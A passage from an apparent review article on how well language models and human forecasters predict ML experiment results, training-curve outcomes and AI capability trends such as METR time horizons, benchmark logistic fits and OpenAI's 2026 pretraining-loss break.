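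Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, since every slope is below 1. When an idea changed the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average. But a slope below 1 is normal for a forecaster with incomplete information, because it cannot tell in advance which ideas will have unusually large effects. A person using the forecasts needs the opposite slope, which gives the average actual change for each predicted change. The two slopes multiply to R²:

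$$\text{slope of outcomes on predictions} = \frac{R^2}{\text{slope of predictions on outcomes}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1σ, the average result is therefore about 0.8σ. By the same calculation, the other models' averages are between 0.6σ and 0.75σ. Although the models underestimate changes that turn out to be large, the changes they predict are on average larger than the actual results, so shrinking the predictions should make them more accurate.

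Accuracy also varies greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions have an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. One dog-breed experiment constrained the initial classifier ten times more strongly. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ. GPT-6 Astra, which had proposed the change, also expected it to do harm.

The study finds no tendency for models to favor their own ideas. After adjusting for each model's general optimism and for the quality of the ideas, models rated their own ideas only 0.01σ higher than other models did (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). The choice of model to write the code also matters little. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each carried out the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them.

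Two features of the test probably inflate the models' scores. People have discussed these competitions online for years, so the models' training data may include accounts of what worked. Half of the ideas were also meant to fail, whereas an AI system doing research would normally propose only ideas meant to work, which may be harder to tell apart. But each idea was tested only once, so chance variation in training limits how well even a perfect forecaster could score.

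### Scores on benchmarks that nobody has run

Benchmark designers may want to know how hard a benchmark will be before they build it. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each with a description of the benchmark and how the model was tested. They removed the benchmark's name and any results from the descriptions, converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100, and asked other models to predict the scores.

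| Forecaster | Average error, 2023–2024 | Average error, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the test set | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Average of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Decision trees trained on the descriptions | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

On the 2025 scores, GPT-5 has a skill of 0.36 against the average score and 0.30 against the rule that uses similar descriptions. The second baseline is better because it accounts for some kinds of benchmark being harder than others. Park and colleagues treat results from 2025 as published after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, and GPT-5 did about as well on them, so memory of published results is unlikely to explain most of its lead.

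An average error of 15 points is still large. If GPT-4o would score 60 on a new benchmark, forecasts of 45 and 75 would both be typical. GPT-5 is more useful for ranking the parts of one benchmark by difficulty. When everything else about the test was the same, it picked the harder of two parts much more often than chance, and it was more accurate when the difference in difficulty was larger. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average score. GPT-5 had a lower error than the students on the same questions.

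### Experiments in other sciences

Similar tests exist outside machine learning. In 2025 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues reported that language models beat human experts at predicting neuroscience results. In that test, according to Wen and colleagues, a language model altered the findings in a published abstract but kept the background and methods, and the forecaster had to identify the original. Wen and colleagues consider this task easy because even a small fine-tuned model scored above 80%. An altered finding may fit the surrounding text less well, which gives the forecaster a clue that nobody has before running an experiment. In 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported that language models can predict the results of social science experiments, though Bansal and colleagues note that the models overestimated effect sizes.

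### Extending a training curve

Once a run has started, a forecaster can extend its curve. Researchers have done this for more than a decade, mainly to stop unpromising runs early. A common choice is the power law:

$$\text{loss}(x) = a + b\,x^{-c}$$

Here *x* is the completed share of the run, *a* is the level the loss would approach if training never stopped, and *b* and *c* set how far above that level the loss is and how fast it falls. A program finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best match the measurements so far. Scaling laws are similar formulas fitted to finished runs of different sizes.

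Suppose the loss is 3.79 after 5% of a run, 3.26 after 10% and 2.89 after 20%. A power law with *a* = 2, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5 matches all three points and predicts a final loss of 2.40. The persistence forecast is 2.89. If the run ends at 2.50, the power law's error is 0.10 and the persistence forecast's is 0.39, so the power law has a skill of 0.74 at that point.

Small measurement errors early in a run can change such a forecast considerably. If the middle value had been 3.30 instead of 3.26, the best fit would have had *c* ≈ 0.26 and the predicted final loss would have been 2.18, a change of 0.22. Curve fitting therefore works well on smooth curves but poorly on noisy ones.

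LC-PFN, a more advanced curve fitter, is a neural network trained only on artificial learning curves. It compares the start of a new curve with the shapes it has learned and returns a range of likely continuations. Its only information about the experiment is the numbers on the curve.

### Language models against curve fitters

Zhao and colleagues compare language models with these methods on Tea Leaves, a benchmark of 682 real training runs. The runs cover pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text; fine-tuning, in which it learns from a smaller set of examples; and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, for instance for solving mathematics problems. Pretraining and fine-tuning usually produce smooth loss curves. Reward curves from reinforcement learning are noisy, and in one of the benchmark's examples the noise is as large as the trend.

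Each forecaster receives ten averages from the first fifth of the run. The language models also receive the run's settings, a description and some of the code. The benchmark combines runs by taking the geometric mean of their error ratios (the forecast's error divided by persistence's), so halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out. For example, error ratios of 0.25 and 1.5 have a geometric mean of 0.61, which gives a skill of 0.39 (1 − 0.61). So a skill of 0.66 does not mean that a forecaster removed 66% of the total error.

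| Forecaster | Loss curves (95% interval) | Reinforcement learning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 (0.61 to 0.70) | 0.35 (0.25 to 0.44) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.68) | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.51) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 (0.56 to 0.65) | −0.15 (−0.44 to 0.06) |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.67) | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| Average of similar past curves | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.63) | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.10) |
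| Power law | 0.44 (0.38 to 0.49) | 0.04 (−0.09 to 0.14) |

On loss curves, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is effectively tied with the best curve fitter, LC-PFN, leading it by 0.04 (interval −0.01 to 0.08) on the runs that both forecast. On reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both clearly beat LC-PFN, by 0.29 (0.18 to 0.41) and 0.21 (0.09 to 0.34) respectively.

This result does not extend to language models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the persistence baseline on reinforcement learning because it kept predicting further improvement. Its forecasts were much too high by the end of the run, and predicting improvement helped only on runs where the reward kept rising.

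The advantage also depends on the quality of the records. Zhao and colleagues added 232 runs that individuals and organisations had uploaded to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Each average in these records typically came from 7 measurements, compared with 59 in the main set. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 and LC-PFN's to 0.07. On the reinforcement-learning runs in this group, the three language models reported separately, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than persistence.

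Because the main runs are public, a language model might have seen some of the outcomes in training. A later test used 129 runs that started after 26 September 2026, too late for the models to have seen them. With the full context, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74, ahead of LC-PFN's 0.64. A set of decision trees trained on earlier runs, and given only the start of each curve, scored 0.76, which was not significantly different from the language models' scores. About 85% of these runs were pretraining, so the test provides little evidence about predicting rewards. On the 19 reinforcement-learning runs, the language models scored between 0.28 and 0.41 and the trees scored −0.66.

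### What descriptions and code add

The text helps some forecasts and harms others. On reinforcement learning, it raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43 but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third on pretraining runs whose early curve is misleading because of warm-up, when the training program gradually increases the size of its updates.

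On fine-tuning, the text lowered Claude Opus 5's skill by 0.19. Most of the drop came from runs that went through the same data several times. Given this information, Claude Opus 5 usually predicted that the loss would fall sharply as the trained model memorised the examples. In one run, the loss went from 0.625 at the time of the forecast to 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the text. As a result, its best overall score on loss curves, 0.71, came from the version given only numbers. This was also the only version of any untrained language model that clearly beat LC-PFN on loss curves, though with so many versions compared, one might do so partly by luck.

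Much of the text seems to give the model information only about the kind of run. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the descriptions and settings with those of a different run from the same source, the errors of the two models they tested hardly changed. Most of the real descriptions were templates, so they contained little about the individual run.

A specific description of an experiment can make forecasts much more accurate. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and changed the code of some runs after the first fifth, so that the visible part of the training curve could not show the effect. The change froze the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent words, for the rest of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time of the forecast would have been correct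 in only 46% of pairs.

But freezing the embeddings always made the result worse, so a forecaster could also get all 36 pairs right by assuming that any described change does harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 models. Some runs froze the embeddings, and others unfroze embeddings that had been frozen since early in training. Assuming that every change does harm now got half of the pairs right, as did assuming that every change helps. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 pairs right and Claude Opus 5 got 35, but both were near chance without the descriptions. This is good evidence that the two forecasting models could infer a change's effect from its description. However, the effects were large, and nobody has tested the forecasting models in this way on small or unfamiliar changes.

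### Related runs and tools

Examples of similar runs helped more consistently than descriptions. For each loss curve GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict, a program searched 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings, leaving out close variants of the same experiment, and gave the model their full curves. Its error fell by 39% (24% to 53%). Giving it three random runs instead made no clear difference. But even with similar runs, the error more than doubled on 11% to 16% of the questions.

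A statistical method can use the same examples. FT-PFN, a curve fitter that can take several curves and their settings at once, scored 0.82 with the three related runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80 with the same runs and the text. The overall difference was within the margin of error, though FT-PFN did better on fine-tuning and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on pretraining. Without related runs, FT-PFN scored 0.62 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67. Most of the improvement on loss curves therefore came from the additional data, which both kinds of forecaster could use.

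Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small, two-billion-parameter language model on 918 past runs. It scored 0.68 on loss curves, matching the best large models, but −0.31 on reinforcement learning. Adding more public runs to its training data did not raise its reinforcement-learning score above the persistence baseline. The reason is unclear, but reward scales and training methods differ widely between projects, so past runs may predict new ones poorly.

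Tools improved the forecasts only slightly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked as agents that could read the files, run Python and, in one version, search for papers and code. They often fitted curves to the data. Claude Opus 5 gained about 0.1 on fine-tuning and showed no clear gain elsewhere, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing. Each agent forecast cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer.

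### Why failing runs go undetected

Some training runs fail partway through, for example when the loss jumps and never recovers or the reward collapses. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 such runs with 200 healthy ones. With 2% of the run left before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each had an AUC of 0.73, meaning that they gave a failing run a higher risk than a healthy one in about three of four pairs. With 10% left, GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUC of 0.67 and Claude Opus 5 had 0.61. Decision trees that used only statistics of the training curve scored 0.72 with 2% left and 0.65 with 10% left.

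A more practical test checked each run up to four times and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Random alarms at that rate would catch about 20% of the failures. The decision trees caught 41% (32% to 51%), GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%, and Claude Opus 5 caught 29%. A simple threshold on one logged quantity caught 51%, but 38 of the 100 failures were defined using that quantity, so the comparison excludes the threshold.

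Even the best of these monitors would waste more training than it saves if failures are rare. The trees saved an average of 20% of the training budget on each failing run, but cut off an average of 17% of the budget on each healthy one. If 10 of 100 runs with equal budgets fail, stopping at every alarm would save the equivalent of two full runs on the failures and cut about 15 runs' worth of useful training.

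The most likely explanation is that the logged curves contain little warning. Language models given the code and settings did no better than tree-based models given only the curve, and combining the two kinds of forecast did not clearly help. There may be earlier signs in data that the forecasters were not given, such as the outputs or internal activations of the model being trained. Other researchers have used activations to warn of unstable training, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether activations would help here.

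### Choosing which runs to continue

Researchers often start several runs with different settings and continue only the promising ones. The persistence rule keeps the runs that are currently ahead. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten sets of pretraining runs from two projects, choosing which runs to continue after a fifth of the budget had been used. If a lab had continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in each set, its result would have fallen short of the best run's by an average of less than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. To do as well with persistence, it would have had to continue a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. The forecasts would therefore have saved 34% and 43% of the training budget, respectively, compared with persistence.

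That saving did not appear more widely. Across all kinds of training, when every method had to keep a quarter of the runs, the language models chose better than persistence in 26 comparisons, equally well in 366 and worse in 141. In many sets of runs, the one ahead after a fifth of the budget also finished best, so a forecast could only match persistence or do worse.

A high skill score does not guarantee good choices either. Predicting a final loss that is 0.3 too high for every run in a set lowers a forecaster's skill score, but the forecaster still picks the best run. A forecaster whose errors are smaller but vary from run to run can score higher and pick the wrong one. On one project's pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.80 versus 0.75) but made much worse choices when only one run could continue.

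Zhao and colleagues also tried to forecast the progress of AI research agents, which repeatedly change a program and keep the best version. These agents' scores stay flat for long periods and then jump. No forecaster beat persistence on individual runs. Given the early part of every run on a task, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33, the same as a simple statistical rule. It ranked tasks by remaining improvement somewhat better than the best statistical method did, with a correlation of 0.72 (0.55 to 0.85) compared with 0.54 (0.36 to 0.71).

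## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

Forecasts of AI capability predict measures such as next year's best benchmark score or the length of the tasks that AI will be able to finish. They cover a succession of models over years, whereas a training curve covers one model over days or weeks. Trend extrapolation is the natural baseline for judging an AI forecaster, but analysts can fit very different trends to the same data.

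### A logistic curve for one benchmark

Most benchmark scores cannot pass 100%, so a straight line through them eventually gives impossible values. Analysts usually fit an S-shaped logistic curve instead:

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}\qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad \ln\frac{s(t)}{1-s(t)}=k(t-t_0)$$

Here *s* is the score, *t*₀ is the date at which it reaches 50%, and *k* sets how steeply it rises. The left side of the second form is the log-odds of the score, which rises in a straight line over time. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is almost as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that his early forecasts were too low because he did not fully appreciate this.

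FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much the forecast depends on the data chosen. The best score in late 2024 was 2%, until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%. Epoch AI put the best score at 40.7% at the end of 2025, and Todd put it at 94% in September 2026. The table extends one line from 2% and another from 24% through the 2025 score to September 2026.

| Starting score, late 2024 | Straight line | Logistic curve | Actual score |
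|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% | 94% |

Most analysts would have started from 24%, the record at the end of 2024, and their forecast would have been 39 points too low. Starting from an outdated score gave a better forecast. A curve fitted to more data points is less sensitive to the choice of starting score, but while every model still scores near zero, the data give little indication of when scores will rise steeply.

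The highest achievable score on a benchmark is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a basic curve that runs from 0% to 100%, but notes that faulty questions can cap scores below 100% and that guessing can keep them well above 0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best single model reached 80.9% by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the many models it had run.

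### An exponential for the length of tasks

A measure without an upper limit avoids the ceiling. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out METR's method as two regressions. The first estimates each model's horizon *h* from its successes and failures on tasks of length *t*:

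$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h-\ln t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The second regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date *d*:

$$\ln h=\beta_0+\beta_1 d,\qquad \text{doubling time}=\frac{\ln 2}{\beta_1}$$

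METR used 170 tasks to measure the time horizon of AI models, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon for the models that were the best of their time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the line explained 98% of the variation.

An analyst extrapolates by multiplying the latest horizon, *h*₀, by 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time). When Ajeya Cotra of METR made her 2026 forecasts in January, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The table compares that estimate with three baselines. The rate of tenfold a year comes from *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post that contrasts it with a rate of about threefold a year before 2024.

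| Assumed growth from 5 hours | Opus 4.6 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (persistence) | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months (trend since 2019) | 6.4 hours | 18 hours |
| Tenfold a year (recent models) | 8.1 hours | 61 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | – |

On the logarithmic scale, the seven-month trend has a skill of 0.28 against persistence, and the tenfold trend has a skill of 0.55. This comparison uses only one model, and the tenfold rate may draw on models released after Opus 4.5, which would give it some hindsight. The interval is also wide enough to contain both trend forecasts. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks, that the human times for these were often guesses, and that the best models had nearly saturated the task set.

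Cotra's own median for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. She gave little weight to the new estimate's exact figure of 12 hours and was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. With ten months of the year left, she raised her guess to over 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it. METR was still reporting this difficulty in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

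She also questioned what such long horizons would mean. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging task in mind as a whole, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If an AI system could reliably finish 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects well, its horizon might rise far above any earlier trend without a matching increase in ability.

The measure also has known distortions at shorter task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons would have grown unusually fast in that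 range even if models were improving steadily. The distortion cannot explain the rapid growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty again rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, such as those from ignoring people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At a seven-month doubling time, that would shift the date of any milestone by about eight months. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, but this possibility is untested.

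### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues avoid relying on one set of tasks by joining 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They use 1,324 scores from 179 models and assume that each score depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope α:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big)$$

A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models whose scores link those tests. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fix one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

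The formula does not include dates, but the capability of the best models has risen in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). To forecast a score, an analyst extends this line and puts the predicted capability into the formula. For example, if a benchmark has difficulty 2.5 and slope 4, and the best model has capability 2.0, the predicted score is 12% now, 55% in a year and 92% in two years. Steady progress on the common scale therefore produces the S-curve on a single benchmark.

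Extended for three years from late 2025, the line reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability to METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85:

$$\text{horizon in minutes}=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

With this conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. The 2028 forecast becomes a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the conversion is exponential, so an error of 0.2 units doubles or halves the horizon. The interval also extends far beyond the horizons used to fit the formula.

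A single number for capability hides differences between companies' models. Anthropic's Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's models show the reverse. A forecast for one benchmark should account for these differences, especially when one company holds the record. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the measure, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

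### Exponential growth or a plateau?

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data did not support exponential growth. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point, after which growth slows, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

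That comparison favours the curve from Ge and colleagues, because they fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts three hours for a model whose horizon is two hours, and 54 seconds for a model whose horizon is 36 seconds. Both predictions are 50% too high, so the errors are equal on METR's scale. In seconds, the first error is 200 times as large as the second, and its square is 40,000 times as large. The fit by Ge and colleagues therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, while METR's gives the early ones equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves' errors are not directly comparable. Both errors were also calculated on the data used to fit the curves.

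They explain the apparently exponential growth by modeling the horizon as a product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem at length before answering. As the first curve levels off, the second can keep the product rising quickly. If this model is right, exponential growth lasts only as long as new techniques keep arriving. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

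Later results went against the simple logistic curve, which reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point in June 2025. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, the newest model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of between two and three hours. The curve must have been lower than that in June 2025, so its ceiling is below roughly six hours. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was twice that. The interval for this estimate extends just below six hours, but the model also solved most of the tasks longer than eight hours, which is hard to reconcile with such a ceiling.

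METR's seven-month exponential was also too low. CivAI found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted task length one to three months early, and Opus 4.6 was further ahead. Forecasts based on either curve in February 2026 would have been too low. The two-part model is harder to refute, because a slowdown in growth after June 2026 would still fit it. Ge and colleagues also said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

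Testing each curve on data not used to fit it is a better way to choose between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with several curves and four measures of capability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

### Choosing where the trend begins

The forecasts for the end of 2026 in the table of time horizons differ more than threefold because one trend uses all the data since 2019 and the other uses only recent models. A short fitting window responds sooner to a real change, but it includes few models, so one unusual release can skew the trend. A long window is steadier but keeps projecting the old rate after growth has sped up or slowed down.

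Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts one such change in April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index became 90% faster. Growth in the METR horizon became 40% faster in October of that year. Analysts find such a break by fitting two connected lines and choosing the meeting date that best fits the data. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, which tries this on METR's data, objects that two lines will always fit at least as well as one. The second line is justified only if it improves predictions for later models.

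Breaks in the trend can also come from changes in which company leads. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun that year and still updated, splits the Epoch index by company. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled and they took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, though the record scores alone could be read as the whole field doubling its speed twice. If each company did speed up only once, the second break gives little reason to expect a third.

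When there are few models, the choice of which to include matters. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models using only public models, only the Opus family, or only the largest family of each period. A one-off jump to a larger kind of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the points quite well. A single line fitted across the jump would be steeper and would overshoot if no similar jump followed.

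A fair test of an AI forecaster should therefore fix the trend window before the outcomes are known, and preferably report results for both a long and a short window. For example, a forecaster with a median of 30 hours for the end of 2026 would beat the long-window trend if the actual figure were 40 hours, but lose to the short-window trend if it were 60.

### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

The most dramatic recent break is in a measure that few outsiders could see before November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next:

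$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio depends on the fit, and METR has since given a range of 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Part of the reason is the drop from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, figures quoted in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That drop is about as large as the whole decline that the old slope implies for 2022 to 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026)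 likewise sees little change in the chart from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A window starting at GPT-4 would give an old rate close to zero and make the acceleration look far larger. A persistence baseline, which predicts no change, would have been hard to beat for most of that time.

Whether the new slope will last depends on its cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, OpenAI is catching up, and the decline should slow when the backlog runs out. If the cause is a lasting speedup in research, perhaps because AI now does some of it, the fast decline could continue.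 Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. That fits gw's explanation, though the two companies use different test data.

The two views give very different baselines. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one. The new rate is based on a handful of models spanning less than a year. Mowshowitz also relays a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which might affect the earlier part of the record.

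A break in the loss trend does not justify predicting a steeper trend for other measures. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from before the break, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that using them better raises benchmark scores without changing loss.

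Trends in loss are also relevant to the dispute about plateaus. Ge and colleagues assumed that base models had levelled off because further scaling cost too much. The loss of OpenAI's models stayed flat up to GPT-5.2, which is consistent with that assumption. It has dropped since then, which shows that a component can start improving again after its S-curve appears to have flattened.

### How people did against the trends

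People have forecast these measures for several years, and Epoch AI's review of an AI Digest survey gives one of the clearest records. The survey asked 421 forecasters what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The last column shows the skill of the median forecast against persistence, calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
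|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

Persistence is a weak baseline when scores are rising this fast, and Epoch AI does not compare the forecasts with a fitted trend. The forecasters' written reasons suggest that a trend would sometimes have helped. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some forecasters argued that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from existing scores. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted too high a score, partly because scores on other benchmarks had climbed quickly after reaching the steep part of the curve.

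The same people badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, a 4.8-fold increase from $6.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even a tripling from the correct figure would have reached only $19.2 billion.

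Earlier forecasters also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast long-term risks and nearer events, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, did about as well as subject experts, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups still underestimated AI progress, so subject expertise was evidently not enough to correct the error.

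Todd reached a similar verdict on the previous 18 months in his October 2026 review. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026 was also above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

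He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate. He often chose a figure halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours also fell between the long-term and recent trends, though much closer to the long-term one. Averaging two plausible trends is sensible when neither has clear support, but if the recent trend continues, extending it gives a more accurate forecast.

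### Why 2025 looked right and most forecasts were too slow

FrontierMath shows how both findings can be true. The AI Digest forecasters expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right, while Todd's panel expected less than that a year later. The two groups were different people, and half of those in the AI Digest survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much sooner than most experts or superforecasters do. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the questions as those who expected them later.

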